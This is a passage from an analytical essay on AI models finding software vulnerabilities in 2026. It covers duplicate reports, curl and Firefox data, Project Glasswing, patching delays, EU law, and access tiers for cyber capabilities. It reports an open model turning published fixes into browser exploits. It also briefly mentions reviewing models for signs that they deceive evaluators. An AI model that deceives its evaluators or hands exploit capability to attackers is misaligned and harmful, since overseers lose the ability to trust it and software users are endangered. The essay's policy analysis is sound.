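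Those estimates describe people who searched in different ways. Many people now search for flaws with the same few models, and maintainers receive duplicate reports as a result. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same tools kept reporting the same flaws, according to Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. etn.se's *New problem* reports that the maintainer of HAProxy, a program that spreads traffic across servers, has been told about the same flaw several days in a row.

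But the volume of duplicate reports exaggerates how many flaws are found more than once. If 20 people report one easy flaw and 30 harder flaws get one report each, 40% of the reports concern a single flaw, although 30 of the 31 flaws were reported only once. In Echo's experiment, different models mostly found different issues.

Two searches are more likely to find the same flaws when both are aimed at the right file. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gave ten inexpensive models the files containing 95 flaws that AISLE's system had found, with no hint about the mistakes. In four passes each, the best model found 65 of the flaws, and all ten together found 84. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code but only 31% of those in C, the language of OpenSSL and much other infrastructure. Simecek and colleagues work for AISLE, which has argued that cheap models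 are good enough for this work, but they counted a flaw as found only if the model identified its cause and effect.

Flaws linked to Mythos Preview were harder for other models to find again. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 found two of six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 found none, even though each model had the right file.

Anthropic's public list of its open-source findings showed two duplicates in early September and about 1,650 by 2 November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) interprets the rise as other people finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. In one case, according to VulnCheck, AISLE had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. Some of the duplicates may instead be cases where two of Anthropic's own findings had the same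 cause. The duplicates make up 4.4% of all 37,966 findings. If Anthropic has published all of the duplicates, they make up over a fifth of its 7,349 published findings.

Independent rediscovery of the same flaw has probably become more common for easy flaws in popular software, while most of the difficult ones still have only one finder. Even when rediscovery is common, an attacker who knows of many flaws can usually still exploit at least one. If defenders have an 80% chance of finding and fixing each flaw, independently of the others, an attacker who knows of ten has about an 89% chance of having at least one left (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

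### Signs that flaws are running out

Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox, and Mythos Preview then found 271. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that a newer model had found 81 more. The drop from 271 to 81 could mean that flaws are running out, but the three searches may have differed in length and in which parts of the browser they covered, and different models miss different flaws.

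Firefox's developers have had no relief yet. They now spend 27% of their engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier (何, 2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*). Google's Chrome team fixed a record 429 flaws in June.

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program and library for transferring data that runs in a huge number of devices. In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg (2026) proposed a test based on the age of flaws. If tools can find nearly all flaws, they should soon be finding only recent ones. In April the average age of curl's flaws had not started to fall, and he concluded, "We are not close." But this test will be slow to detect progress, because finding old flaws keeps the average age high until few of them are left.

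The number of flaws in curl also exceeded expectations. In May, its developers forecast that they would publish 55 CVEs in 2026. By September they had published 45 and had 20 more waiting to be published, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] September 18, 2026*. They published 24 in October, according to his 16 October edition, and his 5 December edition lists 19 more for the release due on 9 December, which would bring the year's total to 88.

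The October release came six weeks after the previous one, and the December release will come eight weeks after October's, so the rate has dropped from 4 CVEs a week to about 2.4. The drop might be an early sign of depletion. It might also reflect how much the team could handle, since it has put off a batch of 25 low-severity findings from Anthropic until after the December release.

Serious flaws in curl may be declining faster than minor ones. AISLE had already spent a year on the code when Anthropic's scanner produced 45 findings in November. Within days, the developers had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and judged almost all the rest ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*. But Anthropic had found a high-severity flaw in curl shortly before that.

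A better test of depletion would run the same model with the same budget before and after the fixes. Even then, the second scan might find flaws the first one missed, because one pass in *HoF-Bench* found on average only 68% of what the same model found in four passes.

In July the head of ISRG, the non-profit organisation behind the certificate service Let's Encrypt, wrote confidently about how useful the models are for finding flaws, but said nobody knew whether attackers or defenders would gain overall (ISRG, *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World*, 2026). The evidence since then doesn't settle the question.

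### Who gets the patches

Even if large software makers do run out of flaws to find, their customers benefit only when they install the patches. Suppose that 90% of machines get a patch after seven days and the other 10% after a year. The average exposure is 43 days, and the slow 10% accounts for 85% of it. Patching the fast group after one day instead would reduce the average only to 37 days.

Browsers and phones mostly update themselves, so they get fixes quickly. A hospital may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to approve an update, and a water utility can't easily stop its pumps to install one. The release of a patch can leave these owners worse off until they install it, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw.

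Money and access to good models don't guarantee that an organization can fix vulnerabilities quickly. Quincy Castro, head of information security at Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had used frontier models to find vulnerabilities "they are not equipped to fix". Some components may also lose the people who fix them. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library used in many small devices, will stop work on it in April 2027, and Stenberg doubts that a new team will appear by then.

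In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the Washington think tank CSIS asks Congress to fund help for local utilities, small businesses and open-source projects. The report notes that the strongest results from AI-run defence still come from pilots and controlled tests, so the organisations that most need it may have to wait longest for it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, tries to give defenders a head start. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to companies whose software many others depend on. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* names Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, and about 150 more organisations joined later. The partners search their own software for vulnerabilities, while Anthropic searches open-source projects, pays outside firms to check the findings, and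 reports them privately to maintainers.

Anthropic announced in October that its partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) adds that this figure came from a survey of only some partners, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check these numbers, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without announcing who found them.

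By 22 May, Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about 1,596 flaws, and they had patched 97, or 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, or 12%, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and issued about 23 patches. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to patch the remaining flaws, even with no new reports. That estimate may be too high, because some reports may not need a patch and Anthropic may not know of every fix.

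VulnCheck calls the project's record "a staggering failure". It counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September, and points out that attackers have exploited just two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, finds that part of this criticism goes beyond what Anthropic's numbers support. The 217 come from a list of flaws Anthropic has already published, and it normally doesn't publish a flaw until 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch. The low number of exploited flaws isn't clearly a failure either, since attackers may have had no use for them or the patches may have come first.

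Schneier's complaint in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it is harder to answer. The company has since made its dashboard and list public, but not the 129,000 flaws that make up most of its claimed success.

### Remedies for old weaknesses

If AI mostly amplifies old weaknesses, governments and companies can use remedies proposed long before it, such as paying maintainers and making software companies liable for flaws. If the danger is a new capability, controlling who can use the models makes more sense. The National Academies support both approaches. Their experts think limits on models and on exports of critical hardware could first give defenders time, but long-term security depends on better software, sturdier systems and faster responses everywhere. They also want accepted ways to measure what AI can do, and continuous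 searching for flaws, patching and monitoring instead of occasional security checks.

Galvin quotes Nadya Bliss, a co-author, as saying that security will keep getting less attention than new capabilities unless incentives change. Incentives are also the main weakness of the advice, since an organisation can save money by ignoring most of it.

The most direct remedy is to pay the people who fix shared components. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that seven AI and technology companies and divisions gave $12.5 million for this in March. Split evenly among the 680 projects that have received reports from Anthropic, that would be about $18,000 each, enough for perhaps a month or two of an experienced engineer's time. Poireault describes five larger efforts that companies and foundations launched between May and July. IBM and Red Hat's Project Lightwell is backed by $5 billion, but it concentrates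 on the package versions that Red Hat's business customers use.

Funding can take time to help maintainers. In 2014, OpenSSL had signed contracts that nobody qualified was free to work on, though it did eventually hire enough people. Funding can also add to maintainers' work if it pays for more searching for flaws. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) reports that, with one grant, the foundation contacted 35 maintainers and shared hundreds of potential flaws in the first month. Quintin argues that companies should contribute staff as well as money, which would help sooner.

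Law can also change incentives. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, covers most products that contain software. From 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. From December 2027, manufacturers must also supply security updates, normally for at least five years.

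While the Act was being negotiated, security experts objected that the reports would give governments a list of unpatched flaws, which spies could use or steal. The counterargument is that the duty covers only flaws attackers already use, which are no longer fully secret, and that authorities may delay passing on sensitive reports. Open-source developers feared having to follow rules written for large companies. Seven foundations, including those behind PHP, Python and OpenSSL, responded by drafting common standards, according to The PHP Foundation's *Joining Forces for Open Source Cybersecurity Standards* (2024).

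Liability goes further by making a company pay for the harm caused by flaws in its software. New EU rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They exempt free software developed outside a business, which addresses the usual objection that volunteers would stop publishing code if somebody could sue them. The company that builds such software into a product is responsible instead, so the cost falls on the firms that save money by using open source.

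Safer programming languages would prevent many flaws. *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (Catanzaro, 2026) argues that even experienced developers cannot reliably write secure code in C and C++, which allow memory errors like the one behind Heartbleed. Rust rules out most such errors, though not logic errors. Mozilla, which helped develop Rust, says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++, but a project can still write its new code in a safer language. This would complement scanning well, because nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed in the main *HoF-Bench* runs were in C.

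Faster patching would help with any flaw, old or new. The Eclipse Foundation's *Frontier AI and the next phase of software vulnerability defence* (2026) recommends that Europe treat faster patching as a matter of critical infrastructure. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to receive reports of flaws and coordinate repairs across government and industry. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November that the many flaws found by AI could lead to more outages if companies handled them badly. Releasing patches in stages reduces that risk but leaves some machines exposed for longer.

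A government that runs a clearinghouse for software flaws and also spies faces the conflict Schneier described in 2014 between fixing flaws and exploiting them. US agencies might want to keep some reported flaws secret so they can use them. They should have less reason to do so if rival countries can find the same flaws with similar models, but there is still little evidence that separate searches find the same difficult flaws.

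### Limits on who can use the models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a 30-day government review of frontier AI models before release. CSIS supports the review and wants it to cover cyberattack abilities and signs that a model deceives its evaluators. The review is formally voluntary, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now licenses models in practice. Withdrawing a model also takes it away from the defenders who use it, which is a strong argument for restricting particular users instead.

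AI companies themselves now give approved defenders more access to their models' cyber capabilities than ordinary users get. OpenAI introduced two levels of access for approved defenders in August (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026), and Anthropic has three. In a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 attack tasks, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for users approved for defensive work, and none for approved penetration testers. With penetration-tester access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. The protection therefore depends on how well Anthropic checks the identity of penetration testers and on those testers keeping their accounts safe.

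The main objection to these limits is that they don't bind people who use openly available models. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM 5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August for anyone to download. Mozilla had published fixes for Firefox but not yet shipped them, and the model turned them into attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 of computing. A user who merely opened a web page could have lost saved passwords and any file on the computer.

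The experiment with GLM 5.3 shows that limits on the best models can't protect users between a fix's publication and its release. It doesn't show that openly available models have caught up with restricted ones in general, because GLM 5.3 started from a published fix, which is easier than finding a new flaw.

Supporters of access limits reply that even a few months are valuable, and Firefox is their best example. GLM 5.3 appeared four months after Mozilla shipped the 271 fixes, so nobody could use it to find those flaws in an up-to-date browser. But most of the open-source maintainers Anthropic contacted had not issued a patch by the time GLM 5.3 appeared.
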